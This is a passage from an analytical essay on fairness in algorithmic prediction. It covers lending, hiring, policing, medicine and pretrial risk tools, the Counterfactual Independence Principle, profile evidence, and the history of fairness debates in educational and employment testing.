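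Other objections concern how the principle applies to algorithms. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, argues that on some versions of the duty, people who use algorithms rarely violate it. For example, a judge who sees only a COMPAS score of 8 does not treat anyone's poor schooling as a reason for detention, even if poor schooling raised the score. If the duty concerns only the judge's own reasons, he may not violate it. *Evidence Without Injustice* raises the opposite worry, that the principle applies too broadly and counts against cameras as well as crime forecasts.

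### Are people with equal scores like cases?

A lender might defend itself by saying that it treats like cases alike because it gives the same answer to everyone with the same credit risk. In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) agree that like cases should be treated alike but deny that the lender does this.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach imagine a mortgage lender with a highly accurate tool. One applicant is a single mother who has gaps in her employment because she could not find affordable childcare. Two others are a couple who live in a district with underfunded schools and a polluting highway, where lenders historically refused to make loans. All three are likely to default. A fourth applicant has the same credit risk but has not faced similar injustice. The tool treats all four alike, which Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think is procedurally unjust because the applicants'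 situations differ in a way that matters morally.

They describe structural injustice as a confounding variable, meaning that it affects both the tool's inputs, such as an applicant's postcode, and the outcome it predicts, here default. The tool can remain accurate as long as the injustice persists. If conditions improved, the postcode would stop predicting default.

A lending tool can carry past discrimination forward even if it has no data on applicants' race. American neighbourhoods where lenders refused to make loans to black residents are now hotter because they have more pavement and fewer trees, so the tool could use temperature to predict default. Leaving race out would also make it harder for the lender to detect the discrimination.

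Computer scientists have tried to express the idea of treating like cases alike as a formula. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach discuss a version by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, which requires that, for any two people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here M(x) gives the probability of each decision for x, D measures how much these probabilities differ between x and y, and d measures how different the two people are for the purpose at hand. If d depends only on credit risk, the single mother and the applicant from a more fortunate background are at a distance of zero, so they must have the same chance of a loan. If d also reflects structural injustice, the lender may treat them differently. But the formula only limits how much their treatment can differ and does not require the lender to favour the mother. Someone also has to choose d before anyone can use the formula.

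Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach accept that deciding which similarities matter takes moral judgment. The maxim that we should treat like cases alike doesn't settle this, so their argument needs the further premise that the unjust causes of someone's credit risk are relevant. Eidelson denies something close to this premise when he says that the state owes the abused prisoner nothing beyond what it owes to others in an equally bad position. If he is right, the single mother may have a special claim because she is worse off, but not because injustice caused her credit risk. The argument about like cases therefore can't settle the dispute between him and Hellman.

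Hinsch would object that this approach mixes procedural fairness with distributive justice, which he keeps separate. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach say that sceptics of this kind can accept the practical conclusions without classifying them all as procedural justice.

In practice, their view forbids deciding how to treat someone solely from an algorithm's output. They call this mistake *doxastic negligence*, and a lender can make it even if its decision turns out to be right. The lender should consider options besides approval and refusal, such as a different interest rate, and ask whether a refusal would harm some applicants more than others. If it is reasonably certain that structural injustice has put one applicant at a disadvantage compared with another who looks similar, it should offer the first a more lenient rate. If it is unsure, it should give her the benefit of the doubt while it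 gathers more information.

This could slow many decisions, since structural injustice is widespread. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach answer that efficiency matters far less than avoiding injustice on a massive scale. They add that a lender can act while it remains uncertain, by approving more loans to disadvantaged groups or by treating refusals as easy to revise. But the applicants in their example are likely to default. A loan they cannot repay could leave them worse off, as in Eidelson's mortgage case, so a lower interest rate or some other help may be better for them than easier approval.

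### Four applicants for one job

A hiring case shows how the three accounts differ. Suppose a firm has one place for a trainee electrician and uses a maths test that accurately predicts, for every group, who will finish the training. The table shows four applicants and what each account seems to imply about them.

| Applicant | Chance of finishing | Hellman | Eidelson | Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach |
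|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla, white, good school | 0.75 | No special reason to hire her | No special reason to hire her | No special reason to hire her |
| Aliyah, black, unjustly underfunded school | 0.70 | A reason to discount her low test result | A reason to hire her if it would weaken the racial pattern | Not a like case to Carla, and may deserve more favourable treatment |
| Ben, white, same school as Aliyah | 0.70 | The same reason as for Aliyah | No reason based on the racial pattern | May also deserve more favourable treatment |
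| Dana, black, wealthy family, good school | 0.70 | No reason based on her schooling | Much the same reason as for Aliyah | Depends on how other injustice has affected her |

If the firm follows the scores, it will hire Carla. On Hellman's view, it has a reason to choose Aliyah or Ben instead, and that reason could outweigh a difference of five percentage points if failure would only waste a training place. If a trainee's mistakes could electrocute someone, the firm might have to choose Carla.

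Eidelson thinks it makes more sense to judge the firm's hiring policy than this one decision, because a single hire will barely affect the pattern. If nearly all the firm's electricians are white and the test helps to keep it that way, the firm has a reason to give the test less weight. Ben's disadvantage still carries some weight on prioritarian grounds, though Eidelson gives these only a supporting role in justifying anti-discrimination rules.

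Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach would first have the firm look for other options. For example, it might offer the applicants a short maths course before training begins and then test them again.

To apply Hellman's principle, the firm needs to know why Aliyah and Ben did badly on the test. At most it will know which school they attended, and either of them might have done just as badly at a better one. Hellman thinks that it is enough to act on the best available evidence, and that the reason weakens as a connection to injustice becomes less likely. But if the firm's best evidence is that black applicants have often had unjustly poor schooling, it may wrongly assume that Dana had such schooling and overlook Ben.

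To apply Eidelson's account, the firm would need to predict how its policy will affect racial inequality. That depends on whether other employers would hire the people it rejects, and whether new trainees who failed would reinforce a stereotype. A firm has little evidence about people other than its own applicants and employees. A government can collect much better evidence about a whole labour market, so Eidelson's account is easier for legislators to apply than for hiring managers.

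Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach ask for the most information about individuals. The firm would have to find out how injustice has affected each applicant and what a rejection would do to them, which could mean asking about their families and finances. They acknowledge that collecting this information can violate privacy. Their fallback is to give people the benefit of the doubt, which works better for a lender that can approve several loans than for a firm with one place. If the firm gives the place to Aliyah, it cannot give it to Ben, and it may be just as unsure about him.

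## Would the evidence still be evidence in a just society?

The firm hiring an electrician could not tell whether a poor school had caused Aliyah's low test result. In *Evidence Without Injustice* (October 2025), Michele Loi, Marcello Di Bello and Nicolò Cangiotti proposed a standard that does not require knowing an individual's history. They think we should be more hesitant to use a fact against people if its link to the outcome it predicts, such as the link between a postcode and default, would disappear in a society without the injustice.

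### Two ways to send a patrol

Their argument starts with two algorithms that allocate police patrols. One uses historical crime data to send extra patrols to areas that have had more crime. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city. When someone reports a violent crime, it searches nearby footage for suspects and directs officers to the scene. Both send more police to minority neighbourhoods, because violent crime is more common there. Innocent residents of those neighbourhoods therefore face a higher risk that police will stop, search, arrest or shoot them.

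Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti think the forecasts nevertheless seem less fair than the cameras. They do not claim that cameras are better overall, since cameras may do more harm to privacy.

Error rates do not explain the difference, because both algorithms produce more false positives in minority neighbourhoods. The forecasts may produce more of them than the cameras, since heavy policing inflates an area's crime records. But even if the city required strong enough evidence before acting on a forecast to make the false positive rates match, the forecasts would still seem less fair. The influence of race does not explain the difference either. Redlining, in which American lenders refused to make loans in black neighbourhoods, helped concentrate poverty and crime there, so race affects where both algorithms send police. Hellman's principle counts against both algorithms, and Lazar and Stone's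 applies to both because the algorithms operate in the same unjust society.

Critics of precrime might say that forecasts fail to respect people as agents, but these forecasts are about places, not individuals. The paper also compares two imaginary tools for predicting reoffending, one based on income and ZIP code and the other on stress hormones and heart rate. Neither takes account of a person's capacity to deliberate, but Loi and his co-authors expect many people to find the first more troubling. They cite no survey, and some people might object at least as much to the second.

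Another explanation comes from a debate about evidence at trial. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two cases in which a bus causes harm. In one, a witness who is right about 70% of the time identifies it as a Blue Bus Company bus. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts will usually rely on the witness but not on the market share, although the chance of a mistake is 30% in both cases.

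Enoch and his colleagues compare this to a lottery. Someone whose ticket had a one-in-a-million chance of winning does not know that it lost if she knows only the odds. She does know if she reads the winning numbers in a newspaper, even if the newspaper has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. If she had won, the newspaper would probably have printed her numbers, but the odds would have been the same. They call a belief *sensitive* if the person would most probably not have held it if it had been false.

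Beliefs based on the cameras are sensitive, because the cameras would have recorded no crime if none had happened. The forecasts don't produce sensitive beliefs, because they rely on historical data that are the same whether or not anyone commits a crime tonight. But police also send officers to busy stations and large events because crime is likely there, and few people object to those forecasts, which are no more sensitive.

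### The test and the rule for use

Thieves like busy stations because crowds are distracting and make it easy to go unnoticed. That would be true in a just society too. Loi and his co-authors therefore propose the *Counterfactual Independence Principle*, which consists of a test for evidence and a rule for its use. Evidence passes the test if it would still be probative of the outcome in a nearby possible world without the relevant structural injustices. A nearby world is one that otherwise closely resembles ours. The test has four steps:

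1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence relevant to the outcome.
2. Determine whether that mechanism is part of structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a nearby world without the unjust mechanism, and consider whether the evidence would still indicate the outcome.
4. If it would, the evidence passes. Otherwise it fails.

In a minority neighbourhood, redlining might lead to segregation, then to disinvestment, underfunded schools, a lack of jobs, concentrated poverty and finally crime. Without redlining and segregation, past crime in the neighbourhood would probably be a poor guide to future crime, so the historical data fail the test. Records of several recent break-ins on one block would pass, assuming that burglars return to the same places in any society. Camera footage also passes, because the link between a person at the scene and the image is physical and would hold in a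 just society, even if there were fewer crimes to record.

The station shows how this test differs from sensitivity.

| Evidence | Would it be different if there were no crime? | Would it still indicate crime in a just society? |
|---|---|---|
| Camera footage | Yes | Yes |
| Past crime at a busy station | No | Yes |
| Past crime in a redlined neighbourhood | No | Probably not |

The station also supports the principle better than the cameras do, because it lets us compare two forecasts based on the same kind of data. But patrols at the station affect travellers from all over the city, while patrols in the neighbourhood burden people who are already badly off. Eidelson's prioritarian regard could explain why only the neighbourhood patrols seem unfair. A busy station inside the poor neighbourhood would be a more informative example. The principle would add no objection to heavy patrols there,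 but prioritarian regard would count against them, and it is not obvious which verdict most people would share.

The rule depends on how the evidence is used. If a use is punitive, meaning that it imposes a burden, we should be more cautious with evidence that fails the test than with evidence that passes. If a use is supportive, the evidence's failure is an additional reason for that use. For example, a city could respond to historical crime data with better street lighting or mediation for local disputes instead of more patrols. Evidence that passes faces no extra restriction for either use. A blood alcohol reading would be evidence in any society, so officials may use it to suspend a driver's licence or to offer treatment.

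The principle does not prohibit punitive uses of evidence that fails the test, and Loi and his co-authors do not specify how much caution is enough. They also do not give a single verdict on criminal records. If people reoffend because they return to the same unjust conditions, or if their records reflect discriminatory policing, the records fail the test. If some people reoffend because they are impulsive, which would also happen in a just society, their records would keep some predictive value there.

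They are more confident about ZIP codes and credit. Like Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach, they expect the link to disappear in a just society, because it depends on racial differences in access to wealth. That may go too far, since people with similar incomes might still choose to live near one another, and a ZIP code could then still help predict who will repay.

### Three patients and a scarce drug

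The same approach applies to hospitals. Suppose an algorithm predicts which patients will benefit from a scarce drug, and it gives three patients a low score.

The first patient has a genetic variant that interferes with how his body processes the drug. This would reduce the benefit in any society, so the evidence passes. The second has type 2 diabetes, partly because she had poor access to healthy food and preventive care. If diabetes makes the drug less effective, it would do so in a just society too, although fewer disadvantaged people would have the disease. This evidence also passes. The third has a low income and unstable housing, which predict a poor result because they make it difficult to get to appointments and store medicine. With equal access to care and housing, they would no longer predict a poor result, so this evidence fails.

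Refusing the drug would compound an injustice to both the second patient and the third, so Hellman's principle does not distinguish them. Loi and his co-authors think refusing the third would be harder to justify. They also point out that the hospital could make the drug work as well for her as for others by giving her transport, housing help or a case manager. No such support would make it work better for the second patient.

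This practical difference might explain our reactions without the principle. Imagine a fourth patient who misses appointments because he has chosen to live on a remote island. His low score does not depend on injustice, so the evidence passes the principle's test. But if sending his medicine on the weekly boat would solve the problem, the hospital should do that before refusing him the drug. Hospitals seem to have a reason to remove barriers whenever they can do so cheaply, whatever caused them. The injustice may still matter when removing a barrier is expensive, because society might owe the third patient more effort than the fourth.

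### How much of the evidence would survive?

Evidence can also depend partly on injustice. Suppose a county releases 1,000 defendants and police rearrest 200 of them, a base rate of 20%. Half of those 200 were unemployed, compared with a quarter of the other 800.

The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of this evidence. It is the share of people with the outcome who have the feature, divided by the share of people without the outcome who have it. Here it is 0.50 / 0.25, or 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the formula for updating a probability with such a ratio:

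posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Before we know whether a defendant has a job, the odds of rearrest are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. If he is unemployed, they rise to 0.5, which is a probability of 33%. A direct count gives the same answer, since 100 of the 300 unemployed defendants were rearrested.

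In a just society, people who lose their jobs might not also lose their homes or be pushed into heavily policed places. The ratio would then be lower. The table shows two possibilities, with the base rate held at 20%.

| Society | Likelihood ratio | Risk if unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 2 | 33% |
| Just, if injustice explains nearly all of the link | 1.06 | 21% |
| Just, if injustice explains about half of the link | 1.4 | 26% |

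With a ratio of 1.06, unemployment would be almost no evidence of risk, so its value as evidence clearly depends on injustice. With a ratio of 1.4, it would be weaker evidence than it is now but still worth something. The test allows only a pass or a fail, and it is unclear which applies here. Unemployment would keep some of its probative value, which suggests a pass. But Loi and his co-authors fail the neighbourhood crime data because their value depends "at least in part" on unjust policies, and by that standard unemployment would fail too, as would many other facts about people's lives. It would be better to treat dependence on injustice as a matter of degree and to be more cautious the further the ratio would fall.

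A court could try to do this by using the just-society figure for punitive decisions. If it detained people with a risk above 30%, it would detain an unemployed defendant on the actual figure of 33% but release him on the adjusted figure of 26%. But his risk is still 33%, and anyone he might harm lives in the actual society. Since the lower figure doesn't estimate how dangerous he is, it could at most help the court decide how much of a burden he should bear.

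The base rate would probably be lower in a just society as well. If it were 10% and the ratio stayed at 2, an unemployed defendant would have an 18% risk, which is below the average for all defendants today. Unemployment would still be as strong a piece of evidence as it is now, so it would pass. The second patient's diabetes also passes, because the disease would still make the drug less effective even though a just society would have fewer such patients.

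### What COMPAS and the PSA use

Loi and his co-authors describe both COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) as relying on factors such as "prior arrests, address of residence, or employment status", and expect much of the tools' accuracy to disappear in a just society. The tools' own documents show that this description of the factors fits COMPAS much better than the PSA.

Northpointe's *Measurement & Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) lists the questions behind each COMPAS score. The general reoffending score uses the number of prior arrests and sentences, drug problems, and a scale for school and work. That scale covers school grades and suspensions, whether the person has a job, and how hard it would be for them to find one above the minimum wage. The score for missing court depends partly on how often the person has moved in the past year and how long they have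 lived at their address, which measure housing stability rather than location. COMPAS also has questions about crime in the person's neighbourhood, but they belong to other scales.

The PSA ignores home address, employment, income and education, according to a leaflet from California Courts. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research lists the tool's nine factors, which all concern the defendant's age, charges, criminal record or missed court dates. The PSA counts convictions, not earlier arrests. It could still fail the test, because unequal policing and prosecution affect convictions too. Whether it does depends mostly on why criminal records predict new arrests, a question Loi and his co-authors leave open. Missed court dates resemble the third patient's missed appointments. If someone missed court because he had no way to get there, the court could offer him transport.

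A single score can combine evidence that would still be predictive in a just society with evidence that would not. Northpointe (2011) calculates the COMPAS score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of noncompliance, and problems with school and work. In its example, a 51-year-old man with several arrests for violence, the first at 33, scores 3 out of 10. If he were 25 and had been 16 at his first arrest, he would score 8. Young people would probably commit more violence than older people in a just society too, but age at first arrest partly reflects where police patrol. A judge who sees only the score of 8 cannot tell how much of it comes from youth, policing or unemployment.

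Suppose youth also had a likelihood ratio of 2 in the invented county and would keep it in a just society, while the ratio for unemployment would fall to 1.06. If the two facts are independent both among people who are rearrested and among those who are not, we can multiply their ratios. A young, unemployed defendant then has a 50% risk of rearrest today and would have a 35% risk in a just society with the same base rate. His score as a whole does not clearly pass or fail the test, so an auditor would have to examine each input and how much weight the tool gives it.

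Loi and his co-authors suggest that a risk tool could pass this test if it used only facts about the current case, such as the seriousness of the offence, credible threats, or statements about plans to flee. Northpointe left the current offence out of its violence score because its research found that a current violent offence did not help predict violent reoffending in general. But Northpointe also reports that details of the current offence are very informative for domestic and sexual assault, and the PSA uses a current violent offence to predict violent arrests. A tool limited to such facts might therefore work well for some crimes and badly for others. Where it worked badly, the court would avoid one objection to its tool but make more mistakes.

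### Imagining a just society

Some critics of earlier causal approaches to fairness argue that it makes no sense to imagine changing a person's race while keeping everything else the same, because race is tied to where people live, which schools they attend and what jobs they can get. Loi and his co-authors avoid this problem by imagining that unjust processes are removed instead. But a critic could make a similar objection to their approach, since removing redlining or segregation would also change almost everything else about a society.

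They reply that this would make it impossible to assess any causal link separately from injustice, although many links plainly do not depend on it. Cameras work because of optics, and drugs because of biochemistry. This is a good answer to the claim that every link is entangled with injustice, but few people doubted that cameras would work in a just society. The reply helps less with unemployment or criminal records, where the link depends on institutions that would be different in a just society.

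Another objection is that nobody can know what would happen in a just society. Loi and his co-authors answer that we need only reasonable confidence, based on evidence and causal theories. We can be confident that eyewitnesses would still see and report suspects, and fairly confident that ZIP codes would be less useful to lenders. That may be enough to sort the clearest cases, but not to tell a ratio of 1.06 from one of 1.4. An auditor would need to make that distinction if caution should increase with dependence on injustice. Researchers could compare how well unemployment predicts rearrest in more and less segregated cities, but those cities would also differ in other ways.

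People also disagree about which processes are unjust. The paper relies on policies now widely recognized as unjust, such as redlining, when it applies the test. Someone who thinks that large differences in income are unjust in themselves would imagine a more equal society, in which more of today's predictors would stop working. Two auditors could therefore agree about all the causes and still reach different verdicts on the same tool.

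### When help is scarce

The rule for supportive uses is most attractive when there is enough help for everyone. One of the paper's examples is a diabetes prevention programme that uses data on which communities are at high risk. Their risk is high partly because of injustice, which strengthens the case for offering them the programme.

Suppose the clinic has one place left, and two people each have a 30% chance of developing diabetes. Elena's risk is high because her neighbourhood has no affordable fresh food, and Frank's is high because of his genes. Elena's neighbourhood would not predict diabetes in a just society, so under the rule the clinic has an additional reason to choose her. If it does, Frank will go without help although he is just as likely to become ill. Eidelson would presumably see no difference between their claims if they were equally badly off in other ways. A defender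 of the rule could answer that society owes Elena a remedy as well as care, but it is less clear that Frank should go without help so that she can receive it.

In this example, the same use of a prediction can also support one person and burden another. Loi and his co-authors count withholding a drug from a patient as punitive when an algorithm predicts that the patient will benefit less. By the same reasoning, Frank could call the clinic's decision punitive, but the principle would not rule it out, because the evidence about him passes the test. A clinic with limited places would need a further principle for comparing people's claims, which might take into account how much the programme would help each person.

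### Profile evidence at trial

Loi and his co-authors developed their principle after working on similar problems in criminal trials. The leading example in *Profile Evidence, Fairness, and the Risks of Mistaken Convictions* (Di Bello and O'Neil, 2020) is the trial of Neng Vue and Lee Vue, two brothers of Hmong ancestry in Minneapolis. In 1992, someone sent a package of opium to their apartment. An expert testified that 95% of opium smuggling cases in the area involved Hmong people, who made up 6% of the population. The jury convicted the brothers, but an appeal court reversed the convictions because the prosecution had invited jurors to weigh the brothers' ethnicity.

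If we take the testimony at face value, the likelihood ratio is about 0.95 / 0.06, or 16. This would raise a brother's chance of guilt from 50% on the other evidence to 94%. Di Bello and O'Neil accept that such evidence can be probative but argue that using it is unfair. They think innocent defendants have a right not to face a higher risk of mistaken conviction than other innocent defendants on comparably serious charges. Profile evidence violates this right, they argue, because the only innocent people it can count against are those who fit the profile, whereas a mistaken eyewitness could incriminate anyone. The objection does not depend on injustice, and they apply it even to a gene associated with violence. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2024) extends this idea to algorithms by treating a trial as a system that sorts defendants into the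 convicted and the acquitted.

In a later paper, *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026) take a different view of the Vue case. They argue that a profile may be evidence that someone commits a certain type of crime at some point, but not that he committed the particular crime on trial. They imagine four equally common kinds of burglary, in which 40%, 70%, 90% and 95% of the burglars have earlier convictions. The average is about 74%, but the correct figure for a daytime burglary in a wealthy area is 40%. They conclude that courts cannot tell how strong the evidence is, because they rarely have figures for the right kind of crime. The evidence may still have value, though, since even the 40% figure gives a likelihood ratio of about 40 if 1% of the population has a conviction.

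This argument has less force before trial. A judge deciding on release wants to know whether the defendant will commit any new offence, not whether he committed a particular one. Di Bello and his colleagues suggest that this partly explains why people object less to profiles in pretrial decisions. If they are right, a defendant with an accurate risk score cannot complain that the score is evidence about the wrong question, but he could still object that it is evidence only because of injustice. The Counterfactual Independence Principle supports this second objection.

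### Burdens that protect other victims

The principle is hardest to apply when a burden on some disadvantaged people protects others. In a footnote, *Evidence Without Injustice* credits Mathias Risse and Richard Zeckhauser (2004) with the argument that both patrol algorithms may ultimately benefit minority residents, because more police can reduce crime. The paper also cites an estimate that violent crime is on average five times as common in black neighbourhoods as in white ones. If a city sent fewer patrols because its crime data failed the test, some of the harm would fall on people already suffering from the same injustice.

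Suppose extra patrols in one neighbourhood would prevent 20 assaults a year and lead to 200 unnecessary stops. Redlining may explain why the assaults happen there, but that changes neither number. Residents might reasonably want the patrols, or they might think 200 unnecessary stops would be too many. The principle gives the city a reason to look first for a less burdensome way to prevent the assaults, such as street lighting. If lighting would prevent only five, the city would still have to decide whether to add patrols to prevent the other 15.

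Loi and his co-authors add that patrols can be supportive if officers act as helpful neighbours. That would reduce the burden, but the same officer might protect one resident and wrongly stop another on a single shift. The second resident would still have a complaint, even if the patrol were described as supportive.

Di Bello and O'Neil discuss a similar problem in criminal trials. Suppose courts required less proof to convict people without a college education, and these people were also the main victims of crimes by others in the group. Innocent people in the group might benefit overall, because the courts would convict more of the criminals who threatened them. Di Bello and O'Neil still consider the policy unfair, because once an innocent person is on trial, the higher risk of conviction is no longer in her interest, and the state must be able to justify that risk to her as a defendant.

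This reply is less convincing for patrols, because the residents who risk a wrongful stop also benefit from the protection. It applies more readily to pretrial detention. A jailed defendant may come from the neighbourhood that his detention is meant to protect, but the court has singled him out to bear the burden. The court would have to justify that burden to him, and showing that the policy was good for his neighbours would not be enough.

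## How did educational and employment testing separate the validity of scores from the defence of their use?

Psychologists who design tests for schools and employers faced the same problem half a century before the COMPAS dispute. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred American employers from discriminating by race, and people soon asked whether ability tests did so. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the research that followed. Between 1966 and 1976, test researchers proposed several of the fairness criteria that computer scientists use today and showed that some of them conflict, but they never agreed on which one was correct. Testing specialists later argued over whether a test's validity includes the way people use it.

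### Cleary, Thorndike and Darlington

T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, published a definition of test bias in 1966 and again in 1968. She defined a test as biased if predictions based on it are consistently too high or too low for members of a group. To check this, a researcher fits a regression line, which gives the best prediction of students' later college grades from their test scores. If the same line fits both groups, the test is unbiased. In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966) applied this check to the Scholastic Aptitude Test at three racially integrated colleges. At two, she found no significant difference between the lines for black and white students. At the third, the test predicted higher grades for black students than they earned, so she called it slightly biased in their favour.

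Robert Thorndike argued in 1971 that fairness depends on how people use a test. He wanted the share of each group that passes to be proportional to the share that would succeed. In *Bias in Selection*, Cole gives the example of two groups in which 50% and 80% of people would succeed, so the shares selected should also be in the ratio 50 to 80. In the earlier example, the employer hires everyone with a 0.8 chance of success and so takes 500 people from group A and 200 from group B, although 500 and 320 would succeed. Thorndike's rule would have the employer take 120 more people from B, each with only a 0.2 chance of success. Miconi used the same ratio of people selected to people who succeed in 2017 to measure how harsh a tool is towards a group.

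Cole thought Thorndike's idea needed refining, because the people with the strongest claim to fair treatment are those who would succeed if selected. In 1973 she proposed that these people should have the same chance of selection in every group. Hardt and colleagues introduced the same criterion to computer science in 2016, also calling it equal opportunity.

Richard Darlington showed in 1971 that such definitions conflict. He expressed them as correlations, which measure how closely two things vary together, with 0 for no linear relationship and 1 for a perfect one. Let G be a person's group, S the test score and Y later performance. Darlington's versions of the definitions are:

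- Cleary: r(G,S) = r(G,Y) / r(S,Y)
- Thorndike: r(G,S) = r(G,Y)
- Darlington's third definition: r(G,S) = r(G,Y) × r(S,Y)

The first holds if group membership adds nothing to the prediction of performance once we know the score. The third holds if group membership has no further connection with the score once we know the performance, and Cole's equal opportunity model satisfies it. The three lines differ only in that the first divides by r(S,Y) and the third multiplies by it. They can therefore agree only if r(S,Y) is 1, meaning the test predicts perfectly, or r(G,Y) is 0, meaning performance is unrelated to group. The modern impossibility theorems have much the same two exceptions.

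Suppose the correlation between group and performance is 0.2, and the correlation between score and performance is 0.5. Cleary's definition then requires a correlation of 0.4 between group and score, Thorndike's requires 0.2, and the third definition requires 0.1. If the correlation between score and performance were only 0.25, Cleary's figure would rise to 0.8. Under her definition, the worse a test predicts performance, the more its scores can differ between groups. Hutchinson and Mitchell caution that these formulas match the original definitions only if the variables are normally distributed.

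Darlington's own solution was to state the value judgment as a number. A college might decide that a minority student with a predicted grade average of 2.8 is as desirable as a majority student with 3.0. It would then subtract k = 0.2 from every majority student's prediction before ranking the applicants. The prediction comes from the test, but the college chooses k and has to defend it. If k is zero, the college selects the applicants with the highest predicted grades.

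Robert Linn reached a similar view of the formulas in 1976, writing that "values are implicit in the models" and that people need to deal with them explicitly. That year a leading journal devoted an issue to the subject. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, work on quantitative definitions of test fairness then seems to have stopped. Cole concluded in 2001 that three decades of research had produced no agreed way to determine whether a test is fair.

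### From two questions to one concept

Messick (1979), in *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment*, distinguished the scientific question of whether a test measures the characteristic that people take it to measure from the ethical question of whether anyone should use it for a proposed purpose. Researchers can answer the first with evidence about the scores, while the second depends on the potential social consequences of using the test. Messick thought the answers were connected, because a user who does not know what a test measures cannot tell whether it is relevant to the purpose. He also pointed out that interpretations carry values of their own, so it matters, for example, whether a school describes a low score as a lack of intelligence or a lack of preparation.

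By 1989 Messick had combined both questions in a single concept. He defined validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the "adequacy and appropriateness of inferences and actions based on test scores". On this definition, a test can measure a trait well and still not be valid for a particular use. In *Consequences of Test Interpretation and Use* (1998), he also brought reliability and fairness under construct validity, which concerns whether scores reflect the trait, or "construct", they are meant to measure.

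Such a broad concept is hard to apply, and Michael Kane offered a method for doing so. The people responsible for a test write down every claim that leads from the score to the decision, then look for evidence on the claims that matter most. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, describes Kane's example of a college that uses an algebra test to place students in either calculus or a remedial algebra course. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test covers the right skills and that the remedial course teaches them. It also assumes, though this is easy to overlook, that high scorers would do no better in calculus if they took the remedial course first. If the course raised everyone's chance of passing calculus by ten percentage points, even a very accurate prediction of failure would give the college no reason to offer the course only to low scorers.

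### Should "validity" cover use?

Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argued in 2015 that Messick's single concept of validity was a mistake. He proposed asking two questions, "What do these scores mean?" and "Should these test scores be used for X?", and keeping the evidence for each separate. For example, a state might show that a final biology exam closely matches the curriculum. This would support interpreting the scores as a measure of biology knowledge, but it would not show that the state should deny a diploma to students who fail. Conversely, if the exam caused more students to drop out, that would count against the diploma rule but would not change whether the scores measure biology knowledge. Cizek quotes William Mehrens, who observed that the accuracy of a blood test for prostate cancer is separate from the consequences of any treatment that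 follows.

On this view, evidence that scores mean what people think they mean is necessary, but it cannot make up for a lack of evidence about use. Cizek suggests justifying a use by looking at its consequences, its costs, the alternatives (including not testing), and fairness, such as whether people had a chance to learn the material. He recommends borrowing methods from programme evaluation, which already compares the benefits and costs of public programmes. He also points out that nobody has produced the single overall judgment that Messick's definition requires.

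He allows one exception, in which a consequence of a test does bear on what its scores mean. In an experiment that the psychologist Robert Guion described, men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line. When the line was very close to them, the men did worse because their longer arms were cramped. The men's failure rate was a consequence of the test, but it showed that the test partly measured arm length.

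Shepard replied that people cannot judge a test's validity without knowing its purpose. A test for diagnosing one child's reading problems needs different questions and more precision than a test for comparing school systems, so even the evidence that Cizek classes as scientific depends on the intended use. She also objected to narrowing the meaning of "valid". Testing experts have taught judges, legislators and parents to rely on the word, and when experts use it, the public takes it to mean that a test is adequate for its purpose. The 2014 edition of the main American professional standards supports her, since it defines validity in terms of interpretations of scores "for proposed uses of tests".

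Her best example is *Larry P. v. Riles*, a Californian case from the 1970s about the use of IQ tests to place black children in classes for the "educable mentally retarded". The school district argued that children who scored below 75 could not benefit from ordinary lessons. The same test might be good enough for research on how alcohol in pregnancy affects children's thinking. But to justify using it for placement, someone had to show that low-scoring children learned more in the special classes, and there was evidence that those classes were a dead end. A National Research Council panel took this approach in 1982 and held that a valid assessment must help to match children with teaching that works for them.

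Cizek and Shepard would ask the school district for much the same evidence. Cizek would count the results of the special classes as evidence of justification and Shepard would count them as evidence of validity, but neither would accept an accurate IQ score as sufficient. The choice of words still matters in practice, because a vendor can truthfully advertise a harmful test as validated if "valid" covers only the meaning of scores. If the word also covers use, a vendor with evidence only about meaning may let customers assume that the use has been defended too.

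Even Shepard's wider concept of validity does not cover everything that affects whether a test's use is permissible. She leaves out a test's cost, for example, and concentrates on whether the test achieves its intended effects without serious unintended ones. A validity argument for pretrial detention would therefore need evidence that jailing people with high scores prevents crimes, and perhaps that it does not make them lose their jobs and become more dangerous later. Someone who thinks the state has no right to jail people for predicted crimes could accept all of that evidence and still object.

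### The General Aptitude Test Battery

The United States Employment Service had to decide how to use test scores in serving millions of job seekers. It used the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a set of tests of mental ability, perception and dexterity, to choose which applicants to refer to employers. By 1980 it had concluded that the battery could help predict performance in nearly every job. But black applicants scored about one standard deviation lower than white applicants on average, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation lower. (A score one standard deviation below the average is lower than about 84% of scores.) If local offices referred the highest scorers, they would refer few minority applicants.

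The Service therefore began to rank applicants only against others in their own group: black, Hispanic or "other". In an example from the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of a 1989 report, a black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both ranked at the 70th percentile of their groups for one family of jobs, and so had the same place in the queue. The offices gave employers the percentile without the applicant's group, and did not tell applicants that the groups had separate scales. The Justice Department threatened to sue over the practice, which critics called race-norming. In 1986 the two sides agreed that the Service would stop expanding it until a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had reviewed it.

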